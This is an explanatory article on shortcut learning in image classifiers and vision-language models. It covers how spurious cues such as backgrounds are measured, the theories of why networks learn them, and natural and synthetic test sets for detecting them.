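# Shortcut learning in vision models and how natural and synthetic images test for it

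## What it means for a vision model to take a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to reach right answers by a rule other than the one their makers intended. The standard example in computer vision is recognizing cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial image-tagging service gave three photographs of cattle. For a cow on pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach photograph, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also taken by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow".

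It is reasonable to suspect that the service had learned grass as the sign of a cow, but three photographs are not enough to show this, and Beery and colleagues use them only as an illustration. The photographs differ in many ways besides the ground. The figure also lists only five labels for each, so "cow" may have come sixth for the first beach photograph, with a confidence of up to 0.97. Much of the research on shortcuts consists of finding ways to test such suspicions.

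A tagging service like this is an image classifier, which takes a whole image and returns labels. An object detector also locates objects, usually by drawing a box around each one. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, typically a question, and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, defines them more broadly, to include models that return scores or other structured output. All of these models learn from a training set of example images, and their makers then measure them on a test set kept out of training. Makers usually split one collection at random into the two sets, so if nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, nearly all the test cows do too. Testing such a model on photos of cows on beaches would introduce a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested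 on.

A network can also report an object that is absent because the scene usually contains it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of empty green hills, which a network may label as a herd of grazing sheep. Newer models still make both mistakes. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) assembled photographs in which an object appears in an unexpected scene or is missing from an expected one, and found that recent VLMs and detectors did markedly worse on them.

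### The 2020 account of shortcuts

A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to reach its answer, such as outline, texture, colour or background. The intended cue is the one that defines the right answer, such as the animal itself when the task is to name the animal in a photo. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses some other cue, does well on ordinary test images and fails when that cue no longer predicts the right answer.

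That definition follows Geirhos and colleagues, who sort decision rules by how far they generalize. In their example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right.

A network trained to tell stars from moons could learn several kinds of rules. Some fail even on the training images. "Answer star if there is a white pixel" is one of these, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is called overfitting. At least three rules work on the new images as well: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. An ordinary test can't show which of these rules the network uses, because all three cues agree on every image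 in it. When the stars and moons were moved to new positions, the network fell to random guessing, so it had been going by location. A rule based on shape, which is what people intended, would still have worked.

Overfitting and shortcuts both make a model fail on new images. An overfitted model does poorly on the ordinary test set, so routine testing catches the problem, and training on more images of the same kind usually helps. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on that test because its cue also predicts the answer there. Training on ten times as many stars in the same two corners would only strengthen the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that enlarging a collection of photographs does not remove its systematic biases; because cows graze, any large collection of cow pictures will mostly show cows on grass.

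Nothing in the star-and-moon training set makes shape the right choice. The people who set the task prefer shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. What a network learns also depends on its design. Theirs was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not easily have learned the location rule.

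Context can help a model recognise an object. Grass, for example, is fair supporting evidence that a blurred brown shape is a cow. People also recognise objects faster in the settings where they expect them, though their judgement suffers much less than a network's when the context is missing. Using context becomes a problem when the model relies on the grass instead of the cow. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a collection of misleading cues in VLMs, includes everyday cases in which a model takes a person walking with ski poles to be skiing, or a person near a lake to be wet.

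VLMs can also answer correctly without using the image. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, point out that camels usually have humps and birds usually have two wings. A model that answers "two" whenever it is asked how many wings a bird has will be correct on almost every photograph of a bird. "Two" is the prior answer, meaning the one that is usually true of such objects, whatever the image shows.

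*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut and lists three accounts in use. The first is the one above, failure under shift. The second defines a shortcut as a feature whose link with the label is not causal. The third defines it as a feature that is easily upset by adversarial changes, which are changes someone searched for to make the model fail. The paper calls the three accounts complementary, but they do not pick out the same features. A cow's hide looks as it does because the animal is a cow, so hide texture is not a shortcut by the causal account, yet a model that relies on hide alone will fail on a cow caked in mud. A whole field of grass is hard to upset, so the third account would probably not count it as a shortcut, though the other two would. The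 first account is the easiest to test because it needs only conflict images, such as the cow on a beach, in which the intended cue and the suspected shortcut point to different answers.

### Scene understanding in testable terms

Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to say that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its behaviour well enough. They count "scene understanding" among these abilities, and applying the rule to it requires a definition that a model can fail to meet.

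By a workable definition, a model understands a scene for the purposes of a given question if its answer changes when the relevant part of the scene changes and stays the same when only irrelevant parts change. For example, if the question is which animal is in the picture, replacing a cow with a horse should change the answer, but replacing the grass around the cow with sand should not.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) formally distinguishes two kinds of image change. Let $o(x)$ be the answer that an oracle, such as a human judge, gives to image $x$. A change $\Delta x$ is "semantic" if $o(x+\Delta x) \neq o(x)$, and a "nuisance" if $o(x+\Delta x) = o(x)$. A model can fail by reacting to nuisance changes or by ignoring semantic ones. Most research at the time concerned the first failure, but a model that answers "cow" to every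 image also never reacts to a nuisance change, so stability alone does not show that a model classifies images correctly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that training classifiers to withstand small nuisance changes left them more vulnerable to semantic changes than classifiers without that training.

Li and colleagues turn much the same idea into a number. Take cows and horses, each on grass or on sand, with the ground as the suspected shortcut. Collect pairs of images that show the same animal on different ground. Let $S_{\text{ground}}$ be the share of these pairs to which the model gives one and the same answer, minus the share for which the right answers really are the same. Then collect pairs with different animals on the same ground, and compute $S_{\text{animal}}$ likewise. The shortcut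 bias is

$$\frac{S_{\text{animal}} - S_{\text{ground}}}{2}.$$

A model that relies only on the ground gives different answers to the two images in every pair of the first kind, though the right answers are the same, so $S_{\text{ground}} = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same answer to both images in every pair of the second kind, though the right answers differ, so $S_{\text{animal}} = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the bias is 1. Both terms are zero for a model that relies only on the animal.

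The measure works well for two named cues, but without a named cue it counts too much as a shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has an intended cue, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it, because the model's own pattern of answers, mistakes included, meets their definition of a feature. Since this holds for every such model, it cannot be used to distinguish a shortcut from a capability failure, an error that occurs because the model cannot do the visual task. For example, a model might miss the cow on the beach because the cow is forty pixels wide and has the sun behind it. A partial safeguard is to ask the same question about a comparable image without a conflict, as Sun and colleagues do by testing the ordinary original of each altered image.

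The working definition doesn't settle which features are relevant. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat that as a judgement each analyst must make with a particular use in mind. If the question is where someone took the photograph, the sand matters and the cow hardly does. The definition also ignores how the model reaches its answer internally. Applying it is difficult too, because nobody can try every change. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits, mostly to texts, that change the right answer. They note that tests of this type have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure shows the model's rule departs from the right one, but a pass cannot confirm that the two match.

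The ordinary meaning of "understanding" also covers much more. In *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, Williams (2023) discusses a photograph of a few cattle on grass beside a road. A viewer can work out the direction of the sun from the shadows, predict how the picture would look without one of the cows, and find it odd that no fence keeps the herd off the road. An agent in the scene might try to herd them. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) adds recognizing who is doing what to whom and predicting what will happen next. Much of this, though not herding the cattle, could be turned into further questions, each with its own relevant and irrelevant parts of the image.

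### From photographs to generated images

Applying the definition strictly would require photographs of the same cow at the same instant on grass and on sand, which no camera can take. Veitch and colleagues make the general point that nobody observes the counterfactual version of an input, so ordinary data permit only indirect checks. Experimenters can approximate a counterfactual pair with two images that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. How close they get depends on the kind of image.

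| Kind of image | How the cow gets to the beach | What the maker controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image: a photograph with its content unaltered | Someone finds or takes a picture of a cow on a beach | Which photographs go in | Light, pose and distance change along with the ground |
| Distorted photograph | It doesn't; the maker adds noise, blur or fog to an existing picture | Type and strength of the distortion | The grass is still there |
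| Edited photograph | The maker cuts out the cow and pastes it onto sand | The region that changes | Edges, shadows or scale do not fit |
| Rendered scene | Graphics software places a 3D cow on a 3D beach | Every property the software exposes | Surfaces and light look unlike a photograph |
| Generated image | A generative model receives a request for a cow on a beach | The request | The generator ignores part of it, or changes something else |

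The last four kinds are all synthetic images, but papers define "synthetic" differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if it involves modifying existing images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) uses the word only for images made with rendering software and explicitly excludes altered photographs. The two definitions barely overlap, so a claim about "synthetic images" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

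*PUG* (2023), which introduces a set of rendered test scenes, describes "an inherent trade-off between photo-realism and control". The viewpoint and time of day can't be changed in a finished photograph, but in a rendered scene the background can be swapped while the animal stays the same. If a model then recognizes an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background caused the failure. This finding is solid for rendered images but may not hold for photographs, because the look of the images may also matter. *What's in Common?* (2025) suggests that computer-made scenes may be harder for models partly because they differ from the training data. Photographs from the web have the opposite weakness, since a model may have been trained on them.

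The trade-off is uneven across the table. Distortion gives exact control, but over something that has no bearing on cows and grass. Generated images can look more like photographs than rendered ones do and still be harder to control. In preparing altered images for a test of VLMs, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) accepted 120 of 135 candidates for questions about colour but only 110 of 302 for questions about counting. Some of the rejected images were merely ambiguous or badly made, but the pattern fits a generator that tends to revert to familiar numbers of objects. That is a problem because the test looks for the same tendency in the VLM. The study also passed ordinary images through the generator so that they would share the altered images' visual style.

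Vision scientists have also argued for decades over whether to use natural or artificial images in experiments on eyes and brains. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks the two sides are closer than they appear, but grants that the purpose of an experiment sometimes determines the choice. Someone who wants to know the response to a particular set of natural images should use those images, while someone studying how the system computes its responses in general will lean towards artificial ones, which allow stricter tests.

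A vision model's score on one kind of image could support a forecast about more images of that kind, a claim about which cue the model used, or the much larger claim that it understands scenes. Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good test under distribution shift should have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and images on which most current models struggle. The first two conditions directly affect what a score means. The third is advice about where to spend effort, but images chosen because models fail on them are a poor guide to how often models fail elsewhere.

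## Why a high test score does not show which cue a model uses

Suppose a test set holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of horses. In 95% of the photographs of each animal, the cows stand on grass and the horses on sand. That gives 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 horses on sand and 25 horses on grass. In the 950 usual photographs, the animal and the ground are ambiguous cues, meaning that both point to the same answer.

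Rule A classifies by the animal and is right 90% of the time, whatever the ground. Rule B ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "horse" for sand. On this ordinary test, rule A scores 90% and rule B scores 95%, so anyone choosing by test score would pick rule B, which cannot tell a cow from a horse. On a balanced test, where each animal stands on each ground equally often, rule A still scores 90% but rule B drops to 50%. On conflict images alone (cows on sand and horses on grass), rule A scores 90% and rule B scores 0%.

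The usual summary of such differences is worst-group accuracy. The tester sorts the images into groups by class $y$ and suspected cue $a$ (here four groups, such as cows on sand), computes the accuracy of the model $f$ in each, and reports the lowest:

$$\min_{y,\,a}\ \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid y, a\big)$$

The lowest of the four group accuracies is 90% for rule A, if its errors are spread evenly across the groups, and 0% for rule B. Measuring this doesn't require a balanced test set, but it does require knowing which cue to group by, and the groups that matter are often tiny. With only 25 cows on sand, rule A's measured accuracy in that group has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and the lowest of the four measured accuracies will tend to be below the true 90%.

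If every cow stood on grass and every horse on sand, the two conflict groups would be empty, and a perfect version of rule A would give the same answers as rule B, just as with the stars and moons in their usual corners. The imperfect rule A would score 90% and rule B 100%, but a score of 90% would not show that a model uses rule A, because a rule that goes by the ground and misjudges it one time in ten would also score 90%.

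### Mixed rules, unvaried cues and capability failures

Real models rarely follow a rule as simple as A or B. Suppose the animal is clear in 80% of the photographs and unrecognizable in the other 20%. Rule A can only guess on those, and guessing right half the time gives it its 90% overall. The table adds three more invented rules. In every row, worst-group accuracy equals accuracy on conflict images.

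| Rule | What it goes by | Ordinary test | Balanced test | Conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The animal, with a guess when it is unclear | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | The ground | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| C | The animal when it is clear, otherwise the ground | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| D | Whether the animal wears a halter | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| E | The animal, which is much smaller in the conflict photographs | 88% | 70% | 50% |

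Rule C mixes the two cues and ties with rule A on the balanced test. Only the gap between its accuracy on usual images (100%) and on conflict images (80%) shows that it uses both cues. Rule C is also the best rule in the table if future photographs follow the same pattern.

Rule D uses a third cue, the halter, which nobody varied. In this collection, 90% of the horses and 10% of the cows wear one, on either ground. The halter stays with the animal when the ground changes, so rule D's score stays the same and matches rule A's in every column. Distinguishing the two rules would require images of horses without halters and cows with them.

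Rule E never uses the ground, yet its worst-group accuracy is only 50%. The photographer stood farther away for the unusual pictures, and at that distance the rule does no better than chance. Testing the rule on equally small animals on their usual ground would reveal this capability failure. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes a related problem in real networks. Some groups are more complex for a model than others, and accuracy can differ between them even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

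The direction of the errors helps to distinguish a shortcut from a capability failure, but only a little when there are just two animals, because every wrong answer on a conflict image also matches the ground. A score far below 50% does show that the ground influenced the answers, since guessing would score about 50%. A score of exactly 50% could come from guessing or from following the ground half the time.

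This check is much more informative with more classes. For example, a model might classify ten animals, each with its own usual ground, and get 45 of 100 conflict images wrong. If it picked at random among the nine wrong animals, about 5 of the 45 errors would name the animal usually found on the ground shown, compared with nearly all 45 if the ground caused the errors. Models also confuse animals that look alike, such as horses and donkeys, so these errors should be compared with those the model makes about the same animals on neutral ground. For VLMs, the wrong answer to look for is often the prior answer.

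### Why training settles on some cues

Training rewards right answers on images like those in the ordinary test, so, like the test, it can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers. When a background rule scores higher than every available animal rule, it is clear why a network learns it. But networks often rely on the background even though the animal is recognizable in most photographs and an animal rule could score 100%.

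A high test score does not show which cue a model uses, partly because training can produce different models by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on ordinary test images. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and changed only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and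 a copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. Copies of a larger model that had first trained on a far bigger collection showed the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

The spread shows that the copies learned different rules, but it does not show which cues they used. Differences between seeds also explain only part of the drop in accuracy on new images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, the 50 copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Their scores were so similar that most of the drop must come from something the copies share, whether a shortcut or the difficulty of the images.

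Networks may share a tendency to learn the simplest cue that works, known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a cue as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best possible use of it. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, each example has 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough to separate them. Each of the other 49 falls into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four pieces. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough for perfect accuracy.

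To find out which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a number's values between examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple number but did not change when they shuffled the other 49 together. Networks could learn the banded numbers, since those trained without the simple number did so perfectly. In a further version, the simple number could support only 95% accuracy, while each banded number, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple number and scored about 95%, which corresponds to learning rule B in the invented example even though rule A was perfect.

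The evidence is much weaker for photographs than for lists of numbers. Shah and colleagues also built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other, and found that four standard image networks used only the digit. This test is less clean than the one with numbers because the digit allowed 100% accuracy, while a network given only the vehicles reached 95.4%. Nobody counted cuts for the digits and vehicles either. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work depends on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Grass is plausibly simpler than a cow, but the cut-counting definition does not establish this.

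Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, replace simplicity with a broader idea. They separate a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. Their artificial inputs combine a core quantity $z_c$ and a shortcut quantity $z_s$:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

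Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive. An ideal classifier would use both quantities to some extent, much as rule C does, so Hermann and colleagues define bias as how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other cue. Deeper networks were more biased. The effect also appeared in simple images of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two cues. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. This matters for photographs, where the background usually covers more pixels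 than the animal.

Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. With ReLU activation, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the scale of cue $i$ and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 85% of the time therefore outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and uses a quadratic approximation of the network's exact mathematical description. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

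Hermann and colleagues tested more realistic images using Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. This is good evidence that a cue's availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it, matters in pictures too, although availability and predictiveness are hard to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rises as a cue becomes more predictive, and that when several shortcuts are present, the measure can miss one that the network learns later.

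### The margin argument

None of this fully explains why a network that has found a shortcut does not later drop it for a cue that is always right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace the problem to how standard training treats margins. An example's margin is how far the model's score for it falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, standard training pushes it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

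In their toy task the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the shortcut $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of training examples, and the input is

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

where $\delta$ is a long list of random noise. The second entry is the label itself, so a weight of 1 on it solves the task completely. But with $B = 10$, a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin on every example where the shortcut is right. The model can memorize the exceptions from their noise. With $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise entries, and $k$ much smaller than $d$, the squared weights of this solution add up to roughly $1/B^2 + 4k/d$. For 10 exceptions and 300 noise entries that is about 0.14, against 1 for the honest solution. The shortcut plus memorization is cheaper.

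Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 examples with 300 input entries each. It classified every training example correctly but scored under 40%, worse than guessing, on a test where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. They also prove that the shortcut outweighs the perfect cue when the exceptions are few, the noise is long enough and $B$ is large enough. The theorem covers only linear models, and its constants are unspecified, so it gives no exact thresholds for the number of exceptions or the length of the noise.

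Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no availability bias, which seems to conflict with this result, but their setting is different. Their networks have no noise entries to memorize, and in the margin argument, memorizing those entries gives the shortcut its advantage.

If the argument is right, discouraging large margins should reduce reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues tried four ways to discourage them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with standard training to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to identify blond hair and the shortcut is gender, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages of only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied a lot between them. The gains support the argument, but the models still misclassify about a fifth of the images in the worst group, so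 there may be other causes. The theory also assumes that the intended cue is always enough to determine the label, which is not true when, for example, a cow is blurred.

### Is the training objective to blame?

The networks described so far are discriminative classifiers, which learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this objective is the source of the trouble. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable an image is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

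$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Since $p(x)$ is the same for every label, the classifier picks the label with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. For images, Li and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise, once given the label "cow" and once given "horse". It repeats this with many samples of noise and chooses the label with the smaller average error.

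A discriminative network can fit most of its training images from the grass alone, and those images then contribute little to further learning. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the cow. Li and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on text and found that the training signal from majority examples soon vanished for a discriminative model but persisted for a generative one.

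Even if a model learns about the cow, the background can still determine its answer. Bayes' rule shows this for a cow on sand in the invented example, if the two cues are treated as independent within each class. An animal cue that is right 90% of the time favours "cow" by 9 to 1, while the sand favours "horse" by 19 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 9 for "horse", so an ideal generative classifier gets this image wrong. If the animal cue were right 99% of the time, the classifier would answer "cow". Li and colleagues found a similar effect of cue reliability in artificial data. A simple generative method nearly ignored the shortcut when the core cue was very consistent, but did worse than its discriminative counterpart when they made that cue noisier.

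Their main evidence comes from five benchmarks. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the shifted score below is worst-group accuracy. For Camelyon17, it is accuracy on slides from a new hospital, and for FMoW, it is accuracy in the worst region at a later date.

| Benchmark | Standard training, ordinary / shifted | Best of four discriminative methods, shifted | Generative, ordinary / shifted |
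|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative models score highest on shifted data in all five datasets, but on CelebA they lead a discriminative method that balances the classes by just half a point. On CivilComments, their lead comes with a loss of almost 11 points on ordinary data. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they fall on the same trend line as the discriminative models, so their higher scores on shifted data are about what their higher scores on ordinary data would predict.

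The large gap on Waterbirds also depends on a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch to keep the comparison fair, and standard training then reached only 32.2% accuracy in the worst group. Puli and colleagues report 69.1% for standard training on the same benchmark, also without using group labels for tuning, and up to 78.7% with margin control. The two set-ups differ, but a discriminative model can evidently come close to the generative model's 79.4%. The generative model also relied on a pre-trained component that compresses the images. With a simple substitute fitted only to the benchmark's images, its worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still nearly double the from-scratch baseline.

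Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, dispute the claim. They trained a discriminative and a generative network of similar size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) in the same way on artificial data where a shortcut predicted the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data. On film reviews where writing style predicted sentiment 90% of the time, a generative GPT-2 and a discriminative BERT both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but worst-group accuracy was almost zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. Their generative models also did worse than BERT on CivilComments, where Li and colleagues had found the opposite.

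These experiments involve no images, and GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective. In the matched comparison, the generative network describes each number with a single bell curve, which cannot accurately represent a shortcut that clusters around two separate values within a class. This poor fit may explain some of the failure. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that generative training avoids shortcuts in general.

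Some experiments on images also give contrary evidence. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) turned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 into a classifier and compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. They tested both on photographs from 20 classes, replacing the background with one of conflicting colour or texture. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% with conflicting colour and 72.4% with conflicting texture, while OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%. Yet in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) found that classifiers of this type rely on shape far more than texture, so the same kind of model can look robust to one shortcut and weak against another.

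This result points to a bias in the scoring method. The classifier adds up errors over the whole image, so a large background contributes more to the total than a small animal does. The result does not overturn the five comparisons by Li and colleagues, because Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images rather than from a labelled benchmark.

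## Tests built from new photographs

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows is to show it photographs of cows somewhere else, such as by the sea. Unaltered photographs look like the images a model will be used on, but they nearly always differ from one another in several ways at once.

### How researchers collected the photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, and tried to follow the procedure behind ImageNet's own test images as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out, from grids of 48, the ones that showed a given class. The final set has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

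Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet by having online workers photograph indoor objects with a phone app, deliberately varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Borji (2021) notes in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that the set has its own biases, since workers could photograph only common, movable objects that were neither fragile nor dangerous.

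For the main experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues relied on camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. The background at each trap hardly changes, and no photographer frames the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, trained a network on images from ten of them, and tested it on images taken at those ten on other days and at nine new places.

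ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Nobody altered the images for the test, so they count as natural in a loose sense, but they show depictions of objects instead of the objects themselves. ImageNet-Sketch is a similar set made up of sketches.

The images in the last two sets were chosen with the help of a model. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They discarded every photograph that either version classified correctly, even in just one of ten crops, or for which either version gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then picked 7,500 clear images by hand from the rest.

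CounterAnimal tests CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from web images to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the sentence that fits it best, such as "A photo of a flamingo". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured how accurately one CLIP model recognized each animal on each background. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points, and called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". The set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

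| Set | Models and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Most accurate classifier tested, 2019 | 82.9% on the original test images, 72.2% on the new ones |
| ObjectNet | Leading ImageNet classifiers, 2019 | 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet |
| Camera traps | Inception-v3, 2018 | 80.9% at familiar places, 59.0% at new ones |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121, 2019 | About 2%, where people reach about 90% |
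| ImageNet-R | Best model without extra training data, 2020 | 57.8% |
| CounterAnimal | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, 2024 | 85.4% on easy backgrounds, 70.3% on hard ones |

These older figures do not describe the large VLMs in use in late 2026, and some scores have risen since. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), the best of five CLIP models fine-tuned on the camera-trap images scored 80.0%, though the set-up differed from that of Beery and colleagues. The camera-trap images are still used to test how models handle geographic shift, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which introduces a model for recognizing wildlife in new regions.

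### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on where the model started. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted images but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To compare such models, they define effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted images beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

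$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary test images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on shifted ones. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy to expect at a given ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it from 78 standard ImageNet classifiers by fitting a straight line on a logit scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

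The logit scale stretches both ends of the range, so a gain from 95% to 96% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, and the line can never predict more than 100%.

In the results of Recht and colleagues, AlexNet scores 56.5% on the original images and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, while ResNet-152 scores 78.3% and 67.0%. As an illustration, a line through these two points on the logit scale has $a \approx 0.93$ and $b \approx -0.48$. It predicts 69.1% on the new images for a model with 80% on the old ones, and 82.6% for a model with 90%. The two imagined models therefore have effective robustness of $75 - 69.1 = 5.9$ points and $76 - 82.6 = -6.6$ points. The best real model in the table lost almost 11 points, going from 82.9% to 72.2%, but it was still about as robust as its predecessors because the line predicts 72.8%.

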